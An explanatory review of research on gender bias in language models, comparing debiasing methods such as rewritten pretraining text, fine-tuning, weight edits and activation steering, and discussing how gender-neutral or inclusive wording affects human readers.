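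Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the networks' representation of each small patch of an image with a balanced list of male and female words. For each patch, they calculated how far the 20 most similar words leaned towards one gender, then averaged the results for the patches with the strongest lean. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the representations leaned female in the middle of the network, but this lean fell sharply towards the final layer. Male leans persisted or grew. Adding a female direction to the representations in the middle layers changed a "male" guess to "female", while a random change of the same size did not. The guesses therefore depended at least partly on the gender information in these layers.

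The pattern seems to begin in pretraining. The base version of Qwen2-VL, the only base model tested, had similar gender leanings for the occupations examined and a milder version of the late collapse. Chat training therefore did not create the collapse, though it may have amplified it.

This evidence about neutral fine-tuning is indirect in two ways, because the models were trained differently and were given pictures. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave them only the names of female-stereotyped occupations, the female lean grew stronger in the late layers, so we can't assume the collapse occurs in models that only process text. The warning about neutral descriptions still applies to those models, since "the person is arranging flowers" didn't reveal which gender the same model would guess if required to choose.

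Rejecting a stereotype can still lead a model to a gendered answer. When asked to list visual clues before guessing a florist's gender, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but that the occupation is not gender-specific, and then guessed "male".

### Ordinary conversations

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied more typical chatbot use than sorting words or guessing at hidden faces. They replayed real ChatGPT requests as if they came from users with different names, testing six models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini on about 1.1 million prompts covering 66 common tasks. GPT-4o then compared the replies to female and male names without being told which was which. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

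A single difference can be an accident, because a chatbot's replies vary even when the name stays the same. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes:

net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

The two shares would cancel out if women and men received the same mix of replies. On a random sample of requests, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models averaged below 1% on every task. For gender, GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly with those of human judges (0.86).

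Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the reduction in bias. Across four models and a set of tasks, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the finished models than in versions from just before that stage. For example, when the prompt was only "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony an answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished version gave both users the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

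This is good evidence that post-training does more than teach models to denounce sexism, because most such requests have nothing to do with gender. But it does not show that the associations are gone. The study measured only outputs, and GPT-4o was told to ignore minor differences. The study also tested how a chatbot treats its user, not how it describes other people. A model could give Melissa and Anthony the same help and still write a warmer message to a female coworker than to a male one, as models did in the study of persuasive messages.

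Models now often overrepresent women when describing other people. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that women typically made up between 65% and more than 80% of the characters in stories by ten recent models. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, while men did so in only 5. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of invented workers in 41 occupations, found that women were often overrepresented in high-status professions where they are still a minority in reality.

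A general shift towards female characters can leave the differences between occupations in place, just as making "he" less likely for every occupation would not narrow the gap between managers and nurses. Counting female characters can therefore make the old association seem to have disappeared or reversed even if those differences remain. The five occupations that remained overwhelmingly male suggest that some of them did.

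Descriptions of women and men can also stay stereotypical when the proportion of each changes. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked several leading models to write biographies and invent people in various occupations, without specifying a gender in the prompts. Women appeared more often than men across the occupations, but the models used significantly different words for the two, and many of the differences matched stereotypes. Mickel and colleagues warn that adding more women without changing the descriptions may spread these stereotypes further.

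## Do other methods remove more of the association, and at what cost?

Other methods have improved bias benchmark scores more consistently than gender-neutral fine-tuning has, but no known study shows that any of them removes the association. The clearest evidence comes from changing the pretraining text, because researchers can keep everything else the same. Editing a model's weights or internal representations takes much less compute, but it can make the model worse at language or less accurate about people's actual gender. All of this evidence is indirect, since none of these methods trains a model on a fully gender-neutral corpus.

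### Changing the pretraining text

Two language models usually differ in many ways besides the wording of their training text, so comparing them reveals little about the wording's effect. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using a family of models whose training text, training order and many intermediate versions are public. They took versions saved before the last 21 billion tokens (7%) of pretraining and repeated the rest of the training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The original models serve as controls, so the pronouns should account for any difference. Bartl and Leavy's experiment has no such control, and its corpus was about 40,000 times smaller.

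The researchers did this with four models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in stereotyped occupations. For example, a model reads "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were" and chooses "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". Models of every size made fewer stereotypical choices, and the largest went from favouring the stereotypes to favouring their opposites. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell, most clearly in the larger models, while scores on a general test of text understanding hardly changed. Associations that form early in pretraining can therefore still change near its end.

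Almost every "he" in the new text had become "she", so a model could learn to choose "her" more often for everyone. If WinoBias has equal numbers of male and female stereotypes, that change alone would move the score towards 50% but not below it. The reversal in the largest model therefore suggests that its associations with particular occupations also changed, though reversing an association does not remove it. Replacing "he" and "she" with "they" in the same set-up would be the best available test of a gender-neutral corpus, but no known study has done this.

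Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, used rewritten text throughout pretraining to produce a model called FairBERTa. Crowdworkers first produced about 98,600 examples by changing a person's gender, race or age in a passage and keeping the rest. The researchers trained a program on these examples and used it to rewrite passages in RoBERTa's training text. The program could make someone a man, a woman, or a person of non-binary or unspecified gender, so some of the new text was gender-neutral. Rewritten passages replaced the originals, which kept the corpus the same size.

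| | RoBERTa, 16 GB of text | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender (ideal 0) | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (ideal 50) | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Significant association tests (ideal 0) | 53.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 36.7% |
| Language tasks (higher is better) | 83.26 | 83.32 | 84.29 | 84.65 |

HolisticBias measures how often a model gives significantly different probabilities to sentences that differ only in how they describe a person. The association tests measure links in the representations, such as one between male names and careers, but they also cover biases other than gender. The 16 GB comparison is cleaner because Qian and colleagues trained both models, whereas the larger RoBERTa was an existing model. The HolisticBias score fell by 45% with the smaller corpus but only 12% with the larger one, so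 the benefit may not carry over to pretraining on much more text.

Qian and colleagues also fine-tuned the models for five language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. They then measured how often a model's answer changed when the program altered someone's gender, race or age. These are the averages for the models with 160 GB of pretraining text:

| Pretraining text | Fine-tuned on ordinary text | Fine-tuned on rewritten text |
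|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.66% | 3.23% |
| Rewritten | 3.57% | 3.19% |

Some of the benefit of rewriting the pretraining text survived ordinary fine-tuning, which makes this a partial test of whether the association can be recovered. However, rewriting only the fine-tuning text, which is much smaller, worked slightly better. The study also measured how a model reacts to a person's stated gender, not which gender it assumes for an unnamed nurse.

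Rewriting people's identities did not measurably reduce performance on the language tasks, but it put false statements into the training text, in one example changing Queen Victoria into a nonexistent "King Victor".

### Changing the text used after pretraining

Further training can lower a bias score even if the text contains no evidence against the stereotype. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, fine-tuned BERT and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on three kinds of news text: with the genders swapped, with the original gendered words, and with no gendered words. Even training on the original text lowered the StereoSet score somewhat, and training on either of the other two brought it to the ideal of 50.

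The text without gendered words cannot have taught the models that women and men do the same jobs. Liu and colleagues attribute its effect to forgetting, because these models also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. With more training, they tended towards reversed stereotypes, while the score for swapped text stayed near 50. A gender-neutral corpus differs slightly, since it replaces "he" and "she" with "they". But the result shows that an ideal score after neutral fine-tuning could come from general damage to the model.

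The more a model had forgotten, the worse it did when the researchers trained it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Swapped and original text caused about equal forgetting, so the forgetting came from the additional training, not from changing the genders. Adding more text without gendered words made it worse, and penalising the model for departing from its original predictions did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is hard to improve fairness without forgetting, because good fairness scores require large datasets. They tested only two small models and one later task, so other training methods may do better.

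After BERT was trained on swapped text, its representations of neutral phrases such as "pay with cash" were also less similar to whichever pronoun they had been closer to, "he" or "she". The phrases may have become more balanced between the pronouns, or they may only have moved away from both.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, base the training on a model's own associations instead of a fixed corpus. In their method, HEIMAT, prompts such as "This young woman often appears in a hospital, and her job is as a" reveal what the model associates with different people. The researchers then build sets of prompts that differ only in the person and train the model to continue them all in the same way:

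loss = average of *D*(prediction for one prompt, mean prediction for the set)

Here *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so the loss is 0 when the person makes no difference to them. HEIMAT lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for gender from 58.01 to 50.00 and Llama 2's from 60.30 to 54.07, with almost no drop in performance on language tasks.

The results look less consistent when the two kinds of CrowS-Pairs sentence are separated. The table shows how often each model scored the sentence about the disadvantaged group as more likely. It covers all nine of the benchmark's types of bias, although the training targeted only gender and race.

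| | Sentence fits a stereotype | Sentence defies a stereotype | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before | 61% | 43% | 18 points |
| BERT after | 52% | 51% | 1 point |
| ALBERT before | 56% | 40% | 16 points |
| ALBERT after | 55% | 36% | 19 points |
| TinyBERT before | 58% | 43% | 16 points |
| TinyBERT after | 44% | 39% | 5 points |

TinyBERT's overall score fell from 58.16 to 46.22, past the ideal of 50. Lan and colleagues describe a beneficial shift towards anti-stereotypical predictions in both ALBERT and TinyBERT, based on higher scores for the pairs that defy a stereotype. But those scores appear to count choices of the *more* stereotypical sentence, because only then do the scores for the two types of pairs average to the published totals. On this reading, ALBERT became slightly more stereotypical and TinyBERT less so, but TinyBERT now tends to avoid sentences about disadvantaged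 groups, whether the sentences express a stereotype or defy one. TinyBERT's gender score changed little, from 50.76 to 48.09.

### Changing selected weights

Researchers can also change only the parts of a model that seem to matter most for bias. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains small additional networks to calculate changes to a few of a model's upper layers. The training uses sets of three sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" or "fish" in place of "soft". It rewards changes that make the first two sentences equally likely and penalises any change to the probability of the meaningless third.

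BiasEdit lowered the StereoSet gender score of Llama 3 8B from 72.25 to 49.18, but the model's StereoSet score for language ability fell from 95.8 to 82.4, and its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell from 70.0% to 65.2%. The method calculates its changes from the test sentences themselves, so a score near 50 mainly shows that it can equalise the probabilities of sentences it has been given.

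A test with synonyms gives a better idea of whether the change transfers. Xu and colleagues replaced the stereotypical words and their opposites with dictionary synonyms. Before editing, Mistral 7B scored 70.19 with the original words but only 48.20 with the synonyms. After editing, its score with the synonyms rose to 58.17, so the edit introduced a lean that the model had not shown with these words. Some of the synonyms may be unnatural, but the gap between 70.19 and 48.20 suggests that StereoSet partly measures a preference for particular words.

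BiasUnlearn, the method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, damages language ability much less than BiasEdit does. It trains a small adapter to make stereotyped sentences less likely and their opposites more likely, while keeping predictions on unrelated text close to the original. If the score for a type of bias falls below 50 during training, the program swaps the two sets of sentences to push it back up. Llama 3 8B's StereoSet gender score fell from 75.29 to 54.69, and its language-ability score fell only 0.4 points. When the researchers reran BiasEdit on the same model, the language-ability score fell 26 points.

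The improvement carried over to CrowS-Pairs, where Llama 3's gender score fell from 60.31 to 49.62. It also carried over to the chat version of the model, whose StereoSet gender score fell from 68.15 to 51.64 when the researchers added the adapter they had trained on the base model. They conclude that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will also be essentially unbiased. The experiment doesn't show this, because they added the adapter after chat training. To test whether the bias returns, they would have to debias the base model first and then train it further.

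Neither method distinguishes stereotypes from factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues built 2DAMA to remove the stereotypes and keep the facts:

1. They gave the model prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" for 219 professions with a stereotype but no factual gender, and identified the internal signals that lead to "he" or "she".
2. They did the same for 13 pairs of words with a factual gender, such as "king" and "queen".
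3. In each layer they edited, they calculated the smallest change that would make the output uncorrelated with the stereotype signal.
4. They exempted the few directions in the representation that carry mostly factual gender. In one layer, the method erased 712 directions and kept 12.
5. They built the change into the layer's weights, which makes it permanent.

The third step is to find a matrix *P* that minimises the average of |*Px* − *x*|², where *x* is the layer's output, on condition that *Px* has no covariance with the stereotype signal. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Limisiewicz and colleagues use separate numbers for two influences on pronouns, *a* for stereotypes and *b* for factual gender. The table shows the results for Llama 2 13B.

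| | Stereotypes (*a*) | Factual gender (*b*) | *b* divided by *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.3 |
| Edited without step 4 | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.6 |
| 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.7 |

2DAMA halved the influence of stereotypes but also reduced the influence of factual gender by more than a third. Exempting some directions seems to have made the edit milder but not much more selective. In Llama 2 7B, the ratio of *b* to *a* was about 1.5 with or without the exemption, and in Llama 3 8B the ratio was higher without the exemption (1.9 compared with 1.5).

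Part of the decline may also come from a change in wording, because *a* and *b* both shrink if "he" and "she" become rarer. But this would not change their ratio, so it cannot explain why the ratio rose.

The edit erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes in each edited layer, yet half of the stereotypes' influence on pronouns remained. Stereotypes may still reach the output through layers that 2DAMA did not edit. The researchers also measured *a* and *b* on professions they had not used for the edit, and its effect may carry over only partly to those. The edit also erased between 54% and 69% of the covariance with factual gender, which is a lot for a method meant to preserve it.

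The effect carried over only partly to other tasks. On WinoBias, the accuracy gap between sentences that fit stereotypes and those that defy them fell from 35.0 to 27.0 points in Llama 2 13B and from 36.8 to 18.7 in Llama 3 8B. In a translation model based on Llama 2, an edit that used only English prompts barely reduced the corresponding gap in German translations, from 30.5 to 28.5. An edit with Czech prompts lowered the gap in Czech from 26.3 to 18.0, but the difference in accuracy between male and female professionals rose from 2.1 to 14.6. General performance declined moderately. On one set of science questions, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.5% in Llama 3 and from 72.6% to 71.2% in Llama 2 13B.

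### Changing representations while the model runs

The most successful method on a realistic task edits the model's representations each time it runs, without changing its weights. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job candidates whose applications differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked well in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

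To remove the differences, Karvonen and Marks calculated the model's average internal numbers for texts about men and for texts about women. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a gender direction *u*. They then moved every representation *v* to the midpoint *m* between men and women along that direction:

new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*) × *u*

If texts about men average 2 along this direction and texts about women average −1, the edit sets every text to the midpoint, 0.5, and leaves all other directions unchanged. The researchers did the same for race, at every word and in every layer.

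In four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, this edit reduced the differences to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. The main results are for race, but Karvonen and Marks report similar and generally smaller effects for gender. They calculated the directions from short artificial texts, but the edit also worked on real résumés, even when only a college affiliation hinted at a candidate's race. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

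This method stops a candidate's gender from affecting a decision, whereas gender-neutral fine-tuning addresses a model's tendency to assume a gender that nobody has stated. Karvonen and Marks say that the edited model might still associate nurses with caregiving, and caregiving with a gender. The original behaviour also returns when someone switches off the edit. That may not matter to an employer who controls the software, and the model can still use gender normally in other tasks.

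### Results on the four tests

The table combines the tests of wording and remaining probabilities, and splits the recovery test into reading the representations and retraining the model.

| Method | Words, decisions and probabilities | Transfer | Representations | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun swap by Biderman and colleagues | Less stereotyping, reversed in the largest model | Improved on two benchmarks | No known test | No known test |
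| FairBERTa | Less bias, by varying amounts | Small improvement in five tasks | Fewer significant associations | Part of the benefit survived |
| Gender-swapped news text | StereoSet reached 50 | No known test | Ambiguous | No known test of bias |
| HEIMAT | Less bias in most models | Uneven across types of bias | Weaker associations in BERT | No known test of bias |
| BiasEdit | StereoSet close to 50 | Poor with synonyms in one model | No known test after editing | No known test |
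| BiasUnlearn | StereoSet close to 50 | Good | No known test | No known test |
| 2DAMA | Influence of stereotypes roughly halved | Partial | About 99% of covariance erased in edited layers | No known test |
| Edit by Karvonen and Marks | Small differences in interview rates | Good | Neutral along one direction by design | Switching it off restores the bias |

None of the representation tests included training a new probe to detect remaining stereotypes. This is a serious gap because methods with similar benchmark scores can produce models with very different internal representations, as happened with the two versions of BERT-large trained on counterfactual data. The lack of retraining tests is equally serious, because counterfactual augmentation lost part of its benefit when Orgad and colleagues retrained the last layer.

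The best-controlled methods also require the most computing. Qian and colleagues trained FairBERTa on 256 graphics processors, whereas Xu and colleagues needed about five hours to train BiasEdit's gender networks for Mistral 7B. Repeating only the last 7% of pretraining, as Biderman and colleagues did, takes much less computing than starting again, but it requires a saved intermediate version of the model and the original training text. Developers who have only the finished model are limited to fine-tuning or editing it.

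## Is neutral wording worth having if the association remains?

Neutral wording is worth having wherever the words affect people, even if the model that wrote them still associates managers with men. For example, a woman reading a job advertisement sees only the text. Neutral wording does little good when a model ranks applicants or searches their résumés, because the harm then comes from the rankings or search results, which may contain no pronouns to change. Even in text that people read, its effect is limited, since many readers still picture a man when a text doesn't specify gender.

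### What wording does to readers

One argument for neutral wording is that gendered words leave people out. Using "he" for an unknown applicant excludes women and non-binary people. "He or she" still excludes non-binary people, while singular "they" can refer to anyone.

*Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* (Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser, 2016) reviews research on how such wording choices affect people. In English and at least five other languages, masculine words meant for everyone consistently make readers think of men more often. In a mock job interview, women felt a weaker sense of belonging when the wording was "he" than when it was "he or she" or "one". In an Austrian experiment, people considered men a better fit than women for a chief executive's post when the advertisement used the masculine title, but judged the two equally suitable when it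 gave both the feminine and masculine titles. The wording made no such difference for the less senior post of project leader.

The effects of gendered wording on readers depend on the words they read, not on how the writer chose them. So fine-tuning could help readers even if it only suppressed a model's gendered wording.

It is less certain that wording changes what people do. The University of Exeter's *No evidence that using gender inclusive language alone helps women* describes an experiment by Loukas Balafoutas and three colleagues with about 1,100 people each in the UK and Austria. Some read instructions in masculine language and others in inclusive language. The wording did not noticeably affect how willing women or men were to compete for pay or to lead a group. The researchers tested only brief exposure and don't rule out longer-term effects. Their result is also compatible with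 that of the mock interview, because a text can make someone feel unwelcome without changing their next decision.

### Neutral words or words for both genders

If the goal is for readers to think of women as well as men, mentioning both may work better than mentioning neither. In *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024), 2,697 people named celebrities in categories such as politicians and singers. They named more women when the question used forms that include both genders than when it used masculine or neutral wording. However, the main comparison pooled the masculine and neutral versions, so it doesn't show the effect of neutral wording alone.

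Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, tested neutral wording separately. They chose French nouns that people associate about equally with women and men, such as "élève" (student). Participants read a sentence like "The student began to revise", then decided as fast as possible whether a sentence beginning with "he" or "she" was a sensible continuation. These are the average times for the 70 participants in the second experiment:

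| First sentence | Continues with "she" | Continues with "he" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("l'élève") | 1,575 ms | 1,394 ms | 181 ms |
| Both genders ("un·e élève") | 1,467 ms | 1,446 ms | 21 ms |

Readers took longer to accept that the student was a woman after a neutral noun. Combining the masculine and feminine articles almost eliminated the delay. Nearly all the participants were female psychology students, so the size of the effect may differ in other groups.

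In *There are more women in joggeur·euses than in joggeurs*, Tibblin, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023) found instead that neutral forms countered the male bias just as well as forms that name both genders did. They asked 1,018 French speakers to estimate the percentage of women in various groups, and the average estimates for all the inclusive forms were between 49.1% and 50.0%. Spinelli and colleagues suspect that such estimates are too close to the ideal to reveal a small remaining bias. That is plausible, since someone can write "50%" after a moment's thought and still be slower to accept "she". Chat models likewise often give a balanced answer to a direct question but not to an indirect one.

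Both French experiments used nouns without a strong stereotype, so they don't show what happens with "nurse" or "engineer". Most job titles that English readers see are already neutral, but according to Sczesny and colleagues, these readers still associate many of those occupations with one gender.

The advantage of naming both genders may also depend on the language. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* (2025) explains that reformers have mainly added feminine forms in languages with gendered nouns, but have more often removed gender in languages like English. English has no feminine form of "firefighter" to add, but it does have "he or she". In one experiment that Spinelli and colleagues cite, "he or she" gave readers a more balanced impression of a job candidate than "they" or "the applicant" did. *The Gendered Language (R)Evolution* (2025) reports that new pronouns, such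 as the Swedish "hen", reduced male bias more than singular "they" did.

Inclusive wording could produce a more balanced picture by bringing more women to mind or by making men less prominent. Science in School (2026) describes one language reform as making men less prominent, and reports that it led to more favourable attitudes towards women and LGBT people. Most measures cannot separate the two effects, because when someone estimates percentages or names three politicians, each increase for women is a decrease for men. Response times can change separately for each gender. In the table above, responses to "she" were 108 ms faster and responses to "he" were 52 ms slower when the wording named both genders than when it was neutral. This suggests some of both effects, but different people read the two versions, and one group may have been faster in general.

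Making women visible can also have drawbacks. In experiments described in *Language, Cognition, and Gender*, naming both genders made women more visible in occupations but lowered people's salary estimates for the female-dominated ones. In Italian, people found a woman less persuasive when a text called her "professoressa" instead of the masculine "professore".

### Animal stories with few female characters

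Neutral wording can also coincide with a near-absence of women. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models from 2024 and 2025 continue a story in which an animal says "I must go to the river". They varied the animal, the destination and how random the model's word choices were, and collected 23,800 stories. The main character had no gendered pronoun in 57.2% of them, a masculine one in 40.6% (9,673 stories) and a feminine one in 2.2% (513 stories). Among the stories that gave the animal a gender, the masculine share was therefore:

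9,673 ÷ (9,673 + 513) = 95%

In an earlier survey, 1,327 people completed nearly the same story. They used masculine pronouns in 39.9% of their stories and feminine ones in 13.4%, so the masculine share of the two combined was 75%. Because the survey used only the river, the fair comparison is with the models' river stories, where the figures were 31.6% and 2.8%, a masculine share of 92%.

Neutrality explains less than half of the shortage of female characters. If the models had avoided gender just as often in the river stories but split the remaining stories between male and female characters in the same proportions as people did, 8.7% of the stories would have had a female character, 4.7 points below the human figure. The other 5.9 points of the shortage arise because, when the models did specify a gender, they made characters male more often than people did.

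Comparing the models also gives little reason to think that neutrality itself causes the imbalance:

| | Stories without a gendered pronoun | Masculine share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 97% |
| People in the survey | 46.7% | 75% |

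The most neutral model was also the most balanced of the six, while the second most neutral was the least balanced.

Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers encourage neutrality as a safeguard against bias. Their experiment cannot show this, and they chose animal stories partly because they expected that developers had not built safeguards for them. Only two stories used "they" for a single animal. The other neutral stories used "it" or repeated a name such as "the pig", which is normal English for animals but not for people. The study is therefore indirect evidence about neutral wording for people, and even less direct evidence about fine-tuning on a neutral corpus.

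The best support for their concern is that the models avoided gender unevenly. People made birds and cats female more often than they did other animals. The models left gender out of 98.7% of the river stories about birds and 88.6% of those about cats, while people left it out of 64.2% and 52.7%. With dogs, the models avoided gender less often than people did. Neutral wording may therefore have replaced potential female characters more often than male ones.

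### Would an even split be better?

Finkley and colleagues propose training models to distribute genders more evenly, include non-binary and trans characters, and leave some characters' gender ambiguous. This suits fiction, because an invented character, such as a bear, has no actual gender that the model could get wrong.

When a model refers to a real nurse as "he" or "she", it can state the wrong gender. About 87% of US nurses are women, so always choosing "she" would be wrong for about 13% of them. Choosing between "he" and "she" at random would be wrong half the time, whatever the share of women in the profession. Using "they" would not state a wrong gender for any nurse.

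What the user wants should also take priority over a balanced distribution. A parent who asks for a story about a girl bear should get one, and someone who prefers neutral language should be able to have it. When a request doesn't specify gender, the default still matters, but people disagree about what it should be. *What affects people's use of and attitudes toward gender-inclusive language?* (2025) describes inclusive language as highly contested and far from common, and notes that some policies forbid certain forms in schools or official letters.

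Non-binary representation is harder to measure. A split between "he" and "she" leaves out non-binary characters, but "they" doesn't clearly include them, because readers may take it to mean only that the gender is unknown. In Cosmos' *Girlboss or businessperson*, the researcher Stav Atir argues that readers who picture a man behind "businessperson" will probably overlook non-binary people as well as women. A developer who counts only pronouns also can't tell whether a model ever writes about trans people, since a trans woman will usually be "she" in a story.

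Nor would an even split show that an association has gone, because a model can still describe the women and the men differently.

The same idea could apply to training text. Bartl and Leavy suggest rewriting only some pronouns, or only those that refer to people in general. This would keep "she" in the corpus, but it would not balance the genders. In the invented corpus with 80 sentences about male managers and 20 about female ones, rewriting a random half would leave about 40 and 10, which is still four to one. To balance them, developers would also have to swap the genders in some of the remaining sentences.

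### Do the benefits for readers carry over to models?

Bartl and Leavy point out that most research on inclusive training text assumes it will reduce stereotyping in models as it does in people. The experiments on readers are good evidence of how a model's neutral text will affect the people who read it, but not of what a model learns from such text.

In these experiments, people typically read a few words and respond within seconds or minutes. The wording changes who comes to mind, but the researchers don't test whether it changes what readers believe about managers in general. The closest equivalent for a model is a change in the prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged. This appears to have a similar effect, since inclusive German nouns made a model more likely to continue with "women", although "men" remained more likely.

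Training a language model is more like years of reading, and there is much less evidence about how that affects people. Sczesny and colleagues note that the research consists mainly of experiments and call for more work on everyday language. They also report that after training courses, English speakers used slightly more inclusive pronouns, but their attitudes to such language did not change.

Still, readers and models may share one cause of bias. Spinelli and colleagues suggest that French readers interpret neutral nouns as masculine partly because they usually see them with masculine articles. A language model learns from the same kind of pattern. If this explanation is right, readers and models should both benefit from text in which neutral nouns appear with women as often as with men. Neutral rewriting alone doesn't provide such text. Alternatively, the researchers suggest, a male-centred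 culture gives these nouns a male meaning, in which case changing the grammar alone might not help much.

### Where the wording is the aim and where it is not

For some uses, the right words are all users need. *Invisibility and omission*, from EIGE, the EU's gender equality institute, advises against using "he" for unknown people. An editing program that reliably follows this rule works as intended, whatever associations remain in its parameters. The same is true of a customer service model that addresses people correctly. Counting correct and incorrect words is a suitable test for these uses, provided that it counts "they" as incorrect for someone who has asked for "she".

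Neutral words are not always the best choice. Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Highlighting sex/gender vs using gender-neutral language* recommends them when gender is irrelevant or unknown, but suggests naming women, non-binary people and others when the purpose is to make their contributions visible. In Leiden University's *What makes a text 'gender fair'?* (2025), the linguist Benjamin Storme warns that concealing gender in French job advertisements promotes stereotyping.

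When a model ranks candidates, it may output only a list of scores. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply for a job, and an association lowers the women's average score by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the employer interviews the top 10% of applicants, it will interview 11.7% of the men and 8.3% of the women. (The figures are invented, and in several hiring studies the models favoured women instead.) Teaching the model to write "they" would not change these scores.

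Searching résumés carries the same risk, because a program that looks for people similar to past managers can respond to other clues to gender, such as career breaks. Neutrally worded explanations of its choices could also make the program look fairer than it is. Employers therefore need to compare how it ranks applications that differ only in their signs of gender.

Letters of reference need to be checked for both gendered wording and gendered associations. Replacing "she" with "they" keeps a letter from stating the person's gender unnecessarily, but the letter may still praise a woman's warmth where it would have praised a man's leadership. An employer will respond to that description as well as to the pronoun.
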